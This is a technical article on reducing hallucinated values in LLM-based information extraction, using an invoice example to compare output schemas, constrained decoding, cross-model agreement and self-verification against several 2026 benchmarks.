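# Controlling hallucination in information extraction with output schemas, cross-model agreement and self-verification

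## What extraction errors are and how they are counted

Information extraction means filling named fields, such as a date, a price or a dosage, with values from a document. Companies use it to turn invoices and contracts into database rows, and medical researchers use it to collect results from trial reports. Until recently it required hand-written rules or a program trained for one kind of document. *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (Megahed, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer alternative, in which a user names and explains each field in ordinary language and gives this description to a general-purpose model along with the document.

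Information extraction uses two kinds of model. A large language model is a program trained on very large collections of text to predict which piece of text comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. A vision-language model (VLM) also accepts images, such as scans, photographs and charts. A scanned page can therefore reach a model by a text route, where other software transcribes it first, or by an image route, where a VLM receives the page itself. On both routes, the model generates a plausible continuation of its input. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use* that this mechanism produces accurate and invented content with equal fluency, so the wording of an answer doesn't reliably show whether it is accurate.

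### Four outcomes on one invoice

Suppose a small firm scans a supplier's invoice and wants to extract the total, issue date and due date. The invoice shows a total of 1,480.00 and an issue date of 3 March 2026, but it has no due date and no payment terms from which to work one out.

The right output for the due date is null, which marks a field as having no value in the document. If the model returns 2 April 2026 instead, it has fabricated a value. The date looks plausible because many invoices fall due after thirty days, but nothing on the page supports it. If the model returns 1,430.00 for the total, that is a misreading, a wrong value that comes from something on the page, here an 8 that looks like a 3. If it returns null for the total, that is an omission.

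These categories are older than language models. *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor, 1991) describes the scoring for an evaluation in which programs read messages and filled in templates about violent incidents (date, perpetrators, weapons, targets). A filled slot counted as "spurious" if the answer key was blank and "incorrect" if the key held something else. A blank slot was "missing" if the key had a value and "noncommittal" if the key was blank too. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for extraction from PDF files, uses nearly the same scheme and calls the spurious case hallucination. It also distinguishes an explicit null from a field that is absent from the output. If the invoice record has no due-date line, the firm can't tell whether the model found nothing or skipped the field. The benchmark scores structural errors, such as broken or wrongly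 nested output, separately from errors of content. The paper notes that a hallucination can put false information into whatever uses the data, while an omission loses true information.

These outcomes are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. Suppose a document has no due date and the model copies the issue date into the due-date field. This is a misreading, because the model attached a real date to the wrong item. But a scorer that only compares the output with an answer key finds a value where the key has null, and records a hallucination. Hallucination counts made this way can therefore include misreadings. Blank fields can also be hard to classify, as Megahed and colleagues found when four people graded data that two small models had extracted from vehicle recall notices. One notice named the brands Peterbilt and Kenworth and referred readers elsewhere for the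 list of vehicle models. One of the extraction models returned nothing for "vehicle models". Three graders rated that as incorrect and one as mostly correct, and Megahed and colleagues think the blank was defensible. Whether it was an omission or a correct null depended on what "vehicle models" meant.

The meaning of "hallucination" also varies. Megahed and colleagues define it as any incorrect or unsupported output. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* excludes ordinary false positives and uses the word only for answers that do not exist in the context of the task, such as psychiatric terms that older models made up in the style of the official vocabulary. A narrow definition, a value with no basis in the source document, is more useful for judging remedies, because a sharper scan that may fix a misread digit will not stop a model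 from inventing a due date that was never on the page.

### Reading a document and recalling a fact

Many published hallucination figures come from tests in which the model gets no document. A prominent example is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, whose questions are independent of context or tools (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The model has to answer from what it learned in training, or decline. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that gets 90 questions of 100 right, 5 wrong and declines 5 therefore has a rate of 50%. One that gets 40 right, 12 wrong and declines 48 has a rate of 20%, even though it gives more than twice as many wrong answers. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis reported the lowest rate, 4%, for Google's Gemini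 4 Argon. That rate is some indication of how the model behaves when it can't recall an answer, but very little indication of whether it would leave the due date blank when the document doesn't give one.

A model can be much better at answering from memory than at keeping its answers grounded in a supplied document, or the reverse. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored the same 15 models, all from 2025, on both. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on memory and 36.2% on grounding, while Claude 4.5 Opus got 30.6% and 62.1%. The grounding test grades long written answers, so even the grounding score is only a rough proxy for how well a model fills fields.

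Supplying the text does help. The neuroimaging paper argues that hallucinations generally appear when a model must recall something, and that confining it to explicit text makes them far less likely. But the model's memory still affects its answers when it works from a document. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, replaced the names, numbers and dates with fictitious ones of the same type, and put matching questions about both versions to nine models. On questions whose answers were stated outright in the text, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B scored 7.0 points lower on the fictitious version and OLMo 3 7B Think 9.3 points lower. When models failed on fictitious text they rarely gave the real-world answer, so plain recall doesn't explain most of the loss. The due date resembles the questions that the text could not answer,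 where results were mixed. On reasoning questions of that kind, OLMo 3 7B Think scored 5.5 points lower with fictitious content, while the related OLMo 3 7B Instruct scored 4.2 points higher.

### Where fabrication turns up

Schmidt, Finnerty Mutlu and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation*, reviewed 117 publications on extracting data from clinical studies, 17 of which used large language models. The publications linked hallucination to input text in which information was missing or only implied, and to numerical data and complex descriptions. Models made up participant numbers. As in the invoice case, models tuned on reports of randomised trials returned the details that a randomised trial would have had when they received a document of another kind. Implied information is harder to score. A trial report may give the number of patients in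 each group but not the total, or write "10 or 20 mg" and leave the first number without its unit. A person would fill in the missing total or unit, and a scorer has to decide whether a model that does the same has inferred it or invented it.

The review's literature search ended in 2024, and later work suggests that outright invention has become a smaller share of the errors. *Large language models can extract metadata* reports that hallucinations, in the paper's narrow sense of the word, have played little role since GPT-4. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, which tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on orthopaedic studies, most problems were partly correct answers, such as a measure without its range. Other errors were misreadings that attached a surgical technique to the wrong operation. In 2025, the system in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews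 using GPT-4o and o3* was still too inaccurate on numeric fields, though it was useful for text fields when a person also took part. Most of this evidence comes from papers that contain most of what the researchers were looking for, so it is weaker evidence about fields that are usually blank.

### Precision, recall, coverage and false acceptance

Suppose the firm processes 100 invoices, 60 of which have a due date. The model returns 54 of these dates correctly, misreads 3 and omits 3. For the 40 invoices without a due date, it correctly returns null 25 times and fabricates a date 15 times.

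Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct. The model returned 54 + 3 + 15 = 72 dates, so its precision is 54/72, or 75%. Recall is the share of the values in the documents that the model extracted correctly, which is 54/60, or 90%. Neither figure includes the 25 correct nulls. A sample score report in Chinchor's paper also shows lower precision than recall for one slot. It lists 88 correct fills, no incorrect ones, 2 missing and 21 spurious (values where the key had none), which gives a recall of 98% and a precision of 81%.

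Two more measures describe a later check on the output. Suppose the check accepts 48 of the 54 correct dates and 6 of the 18 wrong ones. Coverage is the share of filled fields that the check accepts without human review, here 48 + 6 = 54 of 72, or 75%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong values that the check accepts, here 6 of 18, or 33%. It differs from the share of accepted values that are wrong, which is 6 of 54, or 11%.

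If the firm keeps only what the check accepts, precision rises from 75% to 89% and recall falls from 90% to 80%, because the check also rejected 6 correct dates. If a person reviews the rejected values instead, they can recover those 6 dates but have to look at 18 invoices. Neither option recovers the 3 omitted dates, because the model returned null for them and the check only examines returned values.

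### When most passages contain nothing

A model that rarely invents data can still produce a mostly false dataset if most of the text it searches contains nothing to extract. Polak and Morgan (2023), in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*, report that even in papers preselected by keyword, only about one sentence in a hundred contains the property being extracted. To build a test set for bulk modulus (a material's resistance to compression), they labelled sentences by hand until they had 100 that gave values, by which point they had also labelled 9,164 that did not.

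Suppose a model processes 100 passages that each contain one value and 10,000 that contain none. In the first group, it gets 90 values right, misreads 5 and omits 5. Its precision is then 90 / (95 + F), where F is the number of values it fabricates from the second group.

| Empty passages in which the model fabricates a value | Fabricated values | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 86% |
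| 1% | 100 | 46% |
| 3% | 300 | 23% |

Recall is 90% in every row. In the third row, the model correctly returns nothing for 99 out of 100 empty passages, but more than half of the dataset it produces is still wrong. Its accuracy over all passages, counting correct nulls as successes, is 98.9%. Schmidt and colleagues prefer precision and recall to plain accuracy because, when relevant items are rare, the many easy negatives keep accuracy high however the model does on the rest.

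The result also depends on which passages are in the test. If every passage contains a value, the result is the first row of the table, however the model behaves on text without one. Polak and Morgan report results on data-bearing sentences separately and treat the figure over all sentences as the one that represents real use. The same reasoning applies to fields. Even with the same model and the same tendency to invent values, it is fairly safe to ask for a due date, which nearly every invoice has, but not for a late-payment surcharge that only one invoice in a hundred has.

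### The missing due date under three remedies

A schema specifies the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have. The firm's schema might require a number for the total and a date for each of the other two fields. If the software enforces it by constrained decoding, which blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema, the model cannot return null for the due date. It has to put some date there, which guarantees an error on this invoice. A better schema allows a date or null, so the model can give the correct answer, but 2 April 2026 also satisfies it. Sharpton and colleagues note that a schema shapes the form of the output, and that a fabricated value can still be valid. They credit schemas with making gaps visible, since a person can count explicit nulls and follow them up.

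A second model, run separately on the same scan, may return null where the first returned 2 April. The firm then sends the invoice to a person or a third model. Megahed and colleagues used a third model when classifying research papers. Two models agreed on 82% of the single-valued classifications in a set of 125 papers, and a larger model settled the rest. The 82% measures coverage, not how many of the agreed answers were right. On the invoice, both models may have learned that thirty days is the usual term, and if both return 2 April, the fabricated date passes the check. Sharpton and colleagues therefore treat agreement between models as weak evidence of accuracy and disagreement as a good sign of what needs checking.

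The remedy that takes the least compute is to ask the first model a further question, such as "Is 2 April 2026 given on this invoice as the due date? Answer yes or no." If the model answers no, the date is removed. The model may not say no, because models tend to agree with users and, as Sharpton and colleagues note, to favour their own outputs. To counter this, Polak and Morgan state in their questions that the extracted data may be wrong and explicitly allow a negative answer. With GPT-4, such questions raised precision over all sentences from 42.7% to 90.8%, mostly by removing values extracted from sentences that contained none.

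## Enforcing a schema on long documents: the ExtractBench tests

The firm's invoice schema has three fields, but a schema for a company's quarterly report can have several hundred. The values have to be in a format that a database can load, usually JSON, a text format that writes data as named fields inside braces. A standard JSON reader rejects a whole file over one extra comma, even if all the values are correct.

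### Three strengths of format control

The weakest control is a template in the prompt. The user pastes the schema into the instructions, perhaps with a filled-in example, and asks for JSON in that format. Nothing prevents the model from dropping a field or adding a remark before the JSON.

Validation with retry adds a program that checks the finished output against the schema. If the output fails, the program prompts the model again, often with the error message attached. A model that produces valid output half the time needs two attempts on average. Retries help with invalid JSON but not with a wrong value in valid JSON, as Ray (2026) points out in *The Constraint Tax*.

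Constrained decoding is the strongest control because it acts as the model generates. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer it as a structured-output mode, and open-source tools such as Outlines and XGrammar provide it for self-hosted models.

### How constrained decoding chooses a token

Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for working out which tokens may come next after any partial output. In a number field, for example, the grammar permits a digit or a minus sign but no quotation mark. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does. The software sets the forbidden tokens to zero and divides the others by their combined probability, so that they add up to one again. It picks a token from the new distribution, appends it to the output and repeats the procedure. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues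 (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, s_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt with the document, $s_{<t}$ is the output so far, and $V_C$ is the set of tokens the grammar permits. The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 for a forbidden one, and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens.

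On the invoice with the total of 1,480.00, the 8 looks like a 3. The schema requires a number, and a JSON number can't contain a comma. We assume the model has three candidates for this field and treat each as a single token.

| Candidate | Model's probability | Permitted | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,480.00" (as text) | 0.50 | no | 0 |
| 1430.00 | 0.30 | yes | 0.60 |
| 1480.00 | 0.20 | yes | 0.40 |

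$Z_t$ is 0.50, so the probability of each permitted token doubles. If the software always takes the most probable token, it outputs 1430.00, which fits the schema but is the wrong value. Without the mask, it would have output the correct digits in a format the schema doesn't allow.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that masking cannot lower the probability of the correct answer if the prompt stays the same and the schema permits that answer. The example is consistent with this, since the probability of 1480.00 rises from 0.20 to 0.40. But the quoted "1,480.00" counts as wrong in the proof. If it were accepted as correct, the chance of a correct total would fall from 70% to 40% with masking. The theorem also doesn't apply to the missing due date if the schema has no null, because the schema then rules out the correct answer.

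### What ExtractBench measured

ExtractBench, published by Ferguson and colleagues in February 2026, tests how models handle schemas as large as those companies use. It has 35 PDF files of five kinds, with one schema for each kind. Three annotators spent 67.9 hours on an answer key of 12,867 values, 9,071 of them from quarterly and annual company filings.

The six models were Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For each document, every model received the PDF, the schema and a short instruction, for a total of 210 extractions. The schema specifies how to score each field. Identifiers must match exactly, amounts may differ by up to 0.1%, and another model judges whether two pieces of free text mean the same thing. The pass rate counts each schema field once per document, so a list of a hundred references has the same weight as a list of two. This gives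 3,086 fields per model and 18,516 for all six. An invalid output scores zero on all its fields.

Ferguson and colleagues then repeated all 210 extractions in the providers' structured-output modes. The last column below shows the number of fields for each model, calculated from their published percentages.

| Documents | Average pages | Schema fields | Valid outputs, prompt only | Fields passed, prompt only | Fields passed, schema enforced |
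|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 40 of 60 | 439 of 780 (56.3%) | 423 (54.2%) |
| 6 research papers | 42 | 16 | 14 of 36 | 120 of 576 (20.8%) | 141 (24.5%) |
| 7 résumés | 3 | 31 | 26 of 42 | 240 of 1,302 (18.4%) | 0 |
| 5 sports results | 3 | 12 | 27 of 30 | 45 of 360 (12.5%) | 44 (12.2%) |
| 7 company filings | 60 | 369 | 0 of 42 | 0 of 15,498 | 0 |
| All 35 | 59 | | 107 of 210 | 844 of 18,516 (4.6%) | 608 (3.3%) |

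The 4.6% pass rate is a poor measure of how well the models read. The filings make up 84% of all field evaluations, and no model returned a valid output for any of them. Without the filings, the pass rate is 28.0%. Of the 42 failures on filings, 20 were outputs with an extra comma before a closing brace, which a more tolerant parser would have accepted. The values in those 20 outputs scored zero whether or not they were correct. Another 19 outputs were empty. The two Claude models scored zero on credit agreements because Anthropic's interface limits PDFs to 100 pages.

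Output length seems to matter more than document length. Credit agreements were the longest documents but had the highest pass rate, because a complete answer is short. Research papers have a schema of similar size, but their reference lists bring the average answer to about 25,000 tokens. For the filings, Ferguson and colleagues give an average answer length of 24,400 tokens, but an appendix table lists 2,500 to 3,100 for the same documents. The larger figure is much more plausible for complete JSON, since each filing has about 1,300 values.

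Ferguson and colleagues' figure of 72.9% for accuracy within valid outputs also doesn't match the field counts. Of the 1,874 schema fields in the 107 valid outputs, 844 passed, which is 45%, so the higher figure must use a smaller denominator. The scoring method distinguishes fabricated values from omissions, but the published results include no count of either. ExtractBench therefore provides evidence about whether models can produce a large record at all, but only indirect evidence about hallucination.

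### Why enforcement lowered validity

With constrained decoding, valid outputs fell from 107 in the first run to 77 (51% to 37%), and the best model's pass rate fell from 6.9% to 5.5%. Constrained decoding should at least prevent surplus commas, which together with truncated files caused 40 of the 103 failures in the first run.

Most of the fall in valid outputs comes from schemas that the providers rejected. Each structured-output mode supports only part of the JSON Schema language, and all three providers rejected the résumé schema, which had produced 26 valid outputs when it was just text in a prompt. The Claude models also lost their 7 valid outputs on research papers, bringing the losses to 33. Outside the résumés, the Google and OpenAI models rose from 64 valid outputs to 67, which leaves a net fall of 30.

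Résumés also account for the drop in passed fields, losing 240 while the total fell by 236. This is hard to see in the paper's totals, which give 14.7% for research papers, 7.3% for sports results and 3.0% overall, although the rows above them work out to 24.5%, 12.2% and 3.3%. On research papers, GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2% to 51.0% and GPT-5 from zero to 32.3%. With the schema only in the prompt, both had mostly returned nothing for these documents.

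Ferguson and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the grammar grows with the number of fields, the nesting and the lists, until it exceeds a provider's limits or checking each token leaves the model less capacity for the content. The limits fit the refusals. The claim about capacity is less convincing, since the software masks tokens after the model has computed their probabilities, which takes time but uses none of the model's own computation. The evidence for it is GPT-5's pass rate on credit agreements, which fell from 86.9% to 70.0%. That is a loss of 22 fields out of 130, about as many as would be lost if two of the ten documents failed. The results for this mode don't show validity by document type, so it's hard to tell whether failed documents caused the drop.

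The second explanation is that enforcement prevents the model from returning a partial answer. When the schema is only given in the prompt, a model that has difficulty can skip a section or write null. A grammar with mandatory fields forces it to continue, and it may run out of output tokens before the final brace. This may well be why the filings stayed at zero. Splitting the 369 fields across several smaller schemas is an obvious remedy, but Ferguson and colleagues leave it to future work.

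### Newer models on longer documents

Later in 2026, tests on newer models found that many still could not finish long records. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), at the software company LlamaIndex, built an unrelated benchmark, also called ExtractBench, with 370 business documents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on those of more than 50. The commercial VLMs, which LlamaIndex ran through structured-output modes, often stopped partway through long lists. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, did much better, with 93.6% over all documents, but cost 27.8 cents a page. LlamaIndex's own product came first with 95.6% at 8.1 cents. The company has a commercial interest in this result, and part of the answer key consists of values on which several extraction systems agreed, which may favour systems that make the same errors.

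The company micro1 ran a larger test on 225 documents that averaged 358 pages and about 88,700 fields each. It compared GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all with maximum reasoning, with four commercial extraction products and found that the systems differed mainly in whether they could finish at all. A list that stops early omits entries rather than fabricating them. Neither test used the 369-field schema, so it is unknown whether current models would still return nothing valid for it.

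### Valid records with wrong values

On short records, producing correctly structured output is nearly a solved problem, and the remaining errors are in the values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a question, a schema and a text, which was an encyclopedia passage, a transcribed document or a meeting transcript. GPT-5.4 returned valid JSON for 99.97% of the encyclopedia passages but got every value right in only 48.6% of them. The best model for each kind of text got 83.0% of values right on encyclopedia passages, 67.2% on transcribed documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts. Newer models still produce valid output more reliably than correct values. On the updated leaderboard from Interfaze, which also ranks its own model there, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest value accuracy across all three kinds of text, at 82.0%, while 96.6% of its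 outputs are valid.

Some of this gap comes from differences in wording or order. The benchmark gives no credit for "United States" where the key has "American", and it marks a list in a different order as wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 87.6% on a softer measure that gives partial credit for shared words. Other errors are real, such as when a transcript gave the age range of a product's target market as 15 to 35 and a model returned 25 to 35. Singh and colleagues also turned off reasoning wherever they could, so models may do better with it turned on.

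Studies disagree on whether enforcement narrows or widens the gap. Ray tested models of up to 3 billion parameters on short puzzles and on turning a meeting request into a calendar entry. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, including a receipt and a business card. Singh and colleagues compared three models with and without enforcement on the meeting transcripts. The studies define correctness differently, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

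| Test | Valid outputs, prompt only → enforced | Correctness, prompt only → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, puzzles, three models up to 1.7B | 61.5% → 100% | 19.7% → 11.0% |
| Ray, puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 82.6% → 98.9% | 39.0% → 23.7% |
| Ray, calendar, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% → 100% | 91.5% → 48.0% |
| Chavan, Qwen3-0.6B | 92.9% → 100% | 87.1% → 94.3% |
| Chavan, Llama 3.2 1B | 78.6% → 100% | 77.1% → 98.6% |
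| Chavan, Qwen3-4B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Singh and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 95.6% | 23.7% → 27.0% |
| Singh and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 86.9% → 80.8% | 18.0% → 17.3% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. In Chavan's test, correctness rose by almost exactly as many points as validity, as one would expect if malformed outputs scored zero. On the receipt, two models had written prices as text, and the grammar turned them into numbers with the right digits. Singh and colleagues also score malformed outputs as zero. Dividing their correctness figures by their validity figures shows that Gemini 2.5 Flash got 27.6% of values right within valid outputs without enforcement and 28.2% with it. So enforcement made some otherwise malformed outputs valid but left the accuracy of the values about the same.

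Ray's puzzle score, by contrast, credits a right answer even in broken JSON, so enforcement could not raise the score by fixing the format. When Ray counted only answers that software could use, enforcement lowered the three smallest models' score only slightly, from 12.0% to 11.0%. One of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, became more accurate under enforcement.

The calendar result is harder to dismiss, and this test is the closest of Ray's to extraction because the model only has to copy stated details. Of the 104 failures under enforcement, 102 were wrong only in the duration. In one, the request was for a 30-minute meeting and the model returned a valid entry with 180 minutes. But every output had already been valid without enforcement, and by the formula above, a mask has no effect if it removes nothing. Something else probably differed between the two runs, perhaps the order of fields or the spacing,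 which grammars often fix and validators ignore. Ray also found that SmolLM2's accuracy depended on which software served the model, so a firm would do well to test both modes on its own documents before choosing.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the modes using the same prompt and the same written-out reasoning, on ten models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters. Under these conditions, enforcing the schema on the final answer helped slightly. On a task of joining the last letters of names, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 89.6% to 91.6%. They attribute the losses in earlier studies mainly to prompts that made the model reason inside JSON. Ray similarly advises letting the model work in free text and putting the result into the schema afterwards. In a small comparison of four models, this gave 40.7% correct answers, against 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. All of these tasks need some reasoning,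 so working in free text first probably helps less with a task like copying a date from an invoice.

### Model size

As models get larger, structural errors in their output become rare sooner than wrong values do. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open-weight models, with GPT-4o for reference, on extracting between 5 and about 9 values from each of 995 synthetic emails. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, missing field names occurred in 36.8% of the flawed outputs at 1.5 billion parameters and in 1.2% at 7 billion. Even the 70-billion-parameter model had at least one wrong value in roughly half of its outputs, though a free-text field counted as wrong if it was merely worded differently.

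Enforcement helped the smallest of these models and slightly hurt the others. With the schema both in the prompt and enforced, the 1.5-billion-parameter model had 23% fewer flawed outputs, while the larger models had 2% to 13% more. The 14-billion-parameter model went from 433 perfect outputs to 364. Across all models, complete failures fell from 1,597 to 18, but wrong or surplus entries rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Part of that rise is unavoidable, because a failed output contains no values that could be counted as wrong. Enforcing the schema without also showing it to the model was clearly worse, with 28,903 wrong or surplus entries.

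Model size is a poor guide to accuracy across model families. In the Structured Output Benchmark, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 got 79.8% of values right on text passages and GPT-5 got 79.5%. Chavan found that a 1-billion-parameter model with schema enforcement beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it, but enforcement improved the larger model's results too. Enforcement also can't supply what the model failed to work out. In one of Chavan's tasks, the model had to call two functions, a search and an email. The 0.6-billion model called only the search in every mode, which was valid under the schema. The 1-billion model produced both calls under enforcement, but its email body read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

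### Correct values in the wrong record

A schema can require that every student has a class and a grade, but it cannot ensure that each student is placed in the right class. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) isolated this problem by giving models all the values and asking them only to arrange them. Each task had 48 short records to sort into a nested structure, which a simple program can do perfectly. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Of the misplaced values whose destination could be traced, 98.6% had moved with the rest of their record, so each record still looked coherent.

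The ExtractBench tests showed two kinds of error. Some records were placed under the wrong valid heading, such as a student in the wrong class. Others fell outside the structure because the model closed a bracket too early or too late. A grammar for the shape of the structure eliminated the bracket errors in Ministral 3 8B. With Gemma, it mostly replaced them with a missing group at the end, until the grammar also specified the number of groups. No grammar of this kind can prevent a model from placing a record under the wrong valid heading.

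Two changes to the task worked better. Sorting the input records into the order of the output nearly eliminated wrong headings, and writing each record under its full path (school, class, student) instead of nesting it nearly eliminated bracket errors. With both changes, three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters solved all 48 new synthetic tasks and 48 tasks built from real protein data. Larger models made far fewer errors even without these changes. Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B placed over 99% of values correctly on the first structure, though each solved only 12 of 24 tasks on another structure that had the same number of levels but branched differently.

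If a model extracting line items from an invoice assigns a price to the wrong item, neither checking the output against a schema nor searching the document for the price would reveal the error, because the price does appear on the page. Zhang, Wu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens when a model also has to find the values itself.

### Malformed output as a warning sign

Before constrained decoding was common, broken formatting could help reveal hallucinations. *Automated Review Generation Method Based on Large Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that used Claude 2 in 2023 to write a review of catalysts for turning propane into propylene. The researchers had noticed that hallucinations often disrupted the format of the text, so they required the output to follow a template in XML, which labels each part with tags, and discarded whatever broke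 it. A second filter checked the identifiers of the cited papers. The system generated 875 paragraphs to get 315 acceptable ones, so only 36% passed both filters.

Wu and colleagues don't report how many paragraphs each filter rejected or how many of those contained invented content. They checked other stages of the system by hand. In one check, a doctoral student examined 875 answers to questions about 25 papers and found no false content, from which they conclude with 95% confidence that the hallucination rate is below 0.5%. Their percentages imply 50 correct extractions, 37 missed or incomplete ones and 788 correct blanks. The 0.5% therefore describes how rarely the system answered when a paper had nothing relevant. For the extracted passages alone, the same method gives an upper limit of about 7% on the error rate. These answers had also passed a relevance check and a comparison of five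 repeated runs, so the result doesn't show how well the format filter works alone.

The stage that extracted catalyst data also used XML, but well-formed output did not guarantee accuracy. Single responses had a false positive rate of 35.3%, and combining five runs reduced it to 18.8%. Most of the remaining false positives were correct numbers with the wrong unit or definition.

Ray's puzzles allow a rough test of whether malformed outputs are more likely to have wrong content. Without enforcement, 19.5% of valid outputs and 20% of invalid ones had the right answer, so format didn't predict correctness across all tasks. It did in particular tasks, but in opposite directions. On true-or-false logic, 82% of valid outputs were right, compared with 14% of invalid ones. On arithmetic, the figures were 10% and 43%. These results come from very small models on short problems, and Claude 2 may have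 behaved differently when it wrote whole paragraphs. ExtractBench gives another reason to doubt the link, because its malformed outputs were concentrated in the longest records.

Constrained decoding removes whatever signal format errors provided. If every completed output is valid, a format filter accepts all of them, and its false acceptance rate is 100%. A model that would have broken the template now produces a well-formed record, so the receiving software has no format error to detect. A firm can keep the signal by letting the model answer without constraints, recording whether the answer fits the schema, and enforcing the schema in a second step. With an open-weight model, it could also log $Z_t$, since a low value means that most of the probability lay on tokens the grammar forbade. None of these studies tested whether a low $Z_t$ predicts a wrong value.

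## Fields the document does not contain: the ExtractConf two-prompt test

Under constrained decoding, whether a model can leave the invoice's due date blank depends on how someone wrote the schema. Suppose the firm also wants to know whether the supplier has marked the invoice as paid. Its first schema might be:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "total":    {"type": "number"},
    "due_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"},
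    "status":   {"enum": ["paid", "unpaid"]}
  },
  "required": ["total", "due_date", "status"]
}
```

For an invoice without a due date, every output that fits this schema contains a false one. A safer version changes the three field definitions and leaves the rest alone:

```json
    "total":    {"type": ["number", "null"]},
    "due_date": {"type": ["string", "null"], "format": "date"},
    "status":   {"enum": ["paid", "unpaid", "unclear", null]}
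```

In JSON Schema, "required" means only that the field's name must appear in the output, so a required field can still allow null. Removing `due_date` from the required list would make it optional. The model could then truthfully leave the field out, but without an explicit null, the firm couldn't distinguish a date missing from the document from a field the model skipped. LlamaIndex's ExtractBench scores an omitted field the same as a null, so its results don't separate the two.

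The "unclear" option is for an invoice with a smudged stamp that might read "paid". Null would be wrong there because it means the page has nothing about payment. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) uses a similar design for hospital discharge summaries, where each of 17 flags for how a summary documents an event has three possible values. With only yes and no, a summary that never mentions the event would probably count as a no.

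Some prompts specify a filler value instead of null. The prompt in *SO-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for extracting records from images, tells the model to write "#" in a text field it can't fill and to choose the first allowed value in a closed list, unless the schema provides a default. A person can search for "#" afterwards. But with the firm's first schema, the model would mark every invoice of unknown status as "paid", and nothing in the output would distinguish these from invoices that had been paid.

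### How often models fill a field they cannot answer

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested 13 models on 40 invented social media posts that showed the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text. The models had to describe how people were reacting. They answered in free text, in JSON that allowed null or "insufficient evidence", and in JSON that required a sentiment from a closed list, several themes and a quotation. The table shows how often they made up an answer.

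| Model | Free text | JSON with a way out | JSON without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open-weight models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case of a schema causing fabrication, and allowing null eliminated it. The schema accounts for much less of the fabrication by the seven models in the last row, which mostly described the nonexistent replies in free text too. Haiku wrote a prose explanation instead of JSON in all 40 trials, and a database can't load that, so its 0% is not quite a success.

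Usman also enforced both schemas by constrained decoding on five open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Even when the schema allowed null or "insufficient evidence", the models fabricated values in every trial. None of the 200 outputs used either option for sentiment, themes or quotation, although 12 did for a fourth field, the level of controversy. This is consistent with the formula for constrained decoding, since permitting null helps only if the model already assigns null a higher probability than the values it might invent.

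Fields with a closed list of options are riskier than text fields. On 20 support tickets whose phone calls had no transcript, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's sentiment every time when it had to choose from a list. It never invented a quotation, because it could write in the text field that none was available. With a transcript, GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models filled every field correctly. In a small test of ten trials per model on the social media posts, telling GPT-5.5 not to infer sentiment made no difference when the schema gave it no way to report missing information.

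Just as a schema can require a field, it can require a minimum number of entries in a list. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) tested eight open-weight models of 0.8 to 32 billion parameters on 558 real documents, such as emails, receipts and job advertisements. For 105 documents that contained none of the requested items, the models returned at least one entry 34.9% of the time when there was no minimum. A minimum of one raised this to 42.3% when it was only in the prompt and to 82.4% when the decoder enforced it. When the decoder enforced the minimum but allowed "N/A" as an entry, the rate fell to 30.0%.

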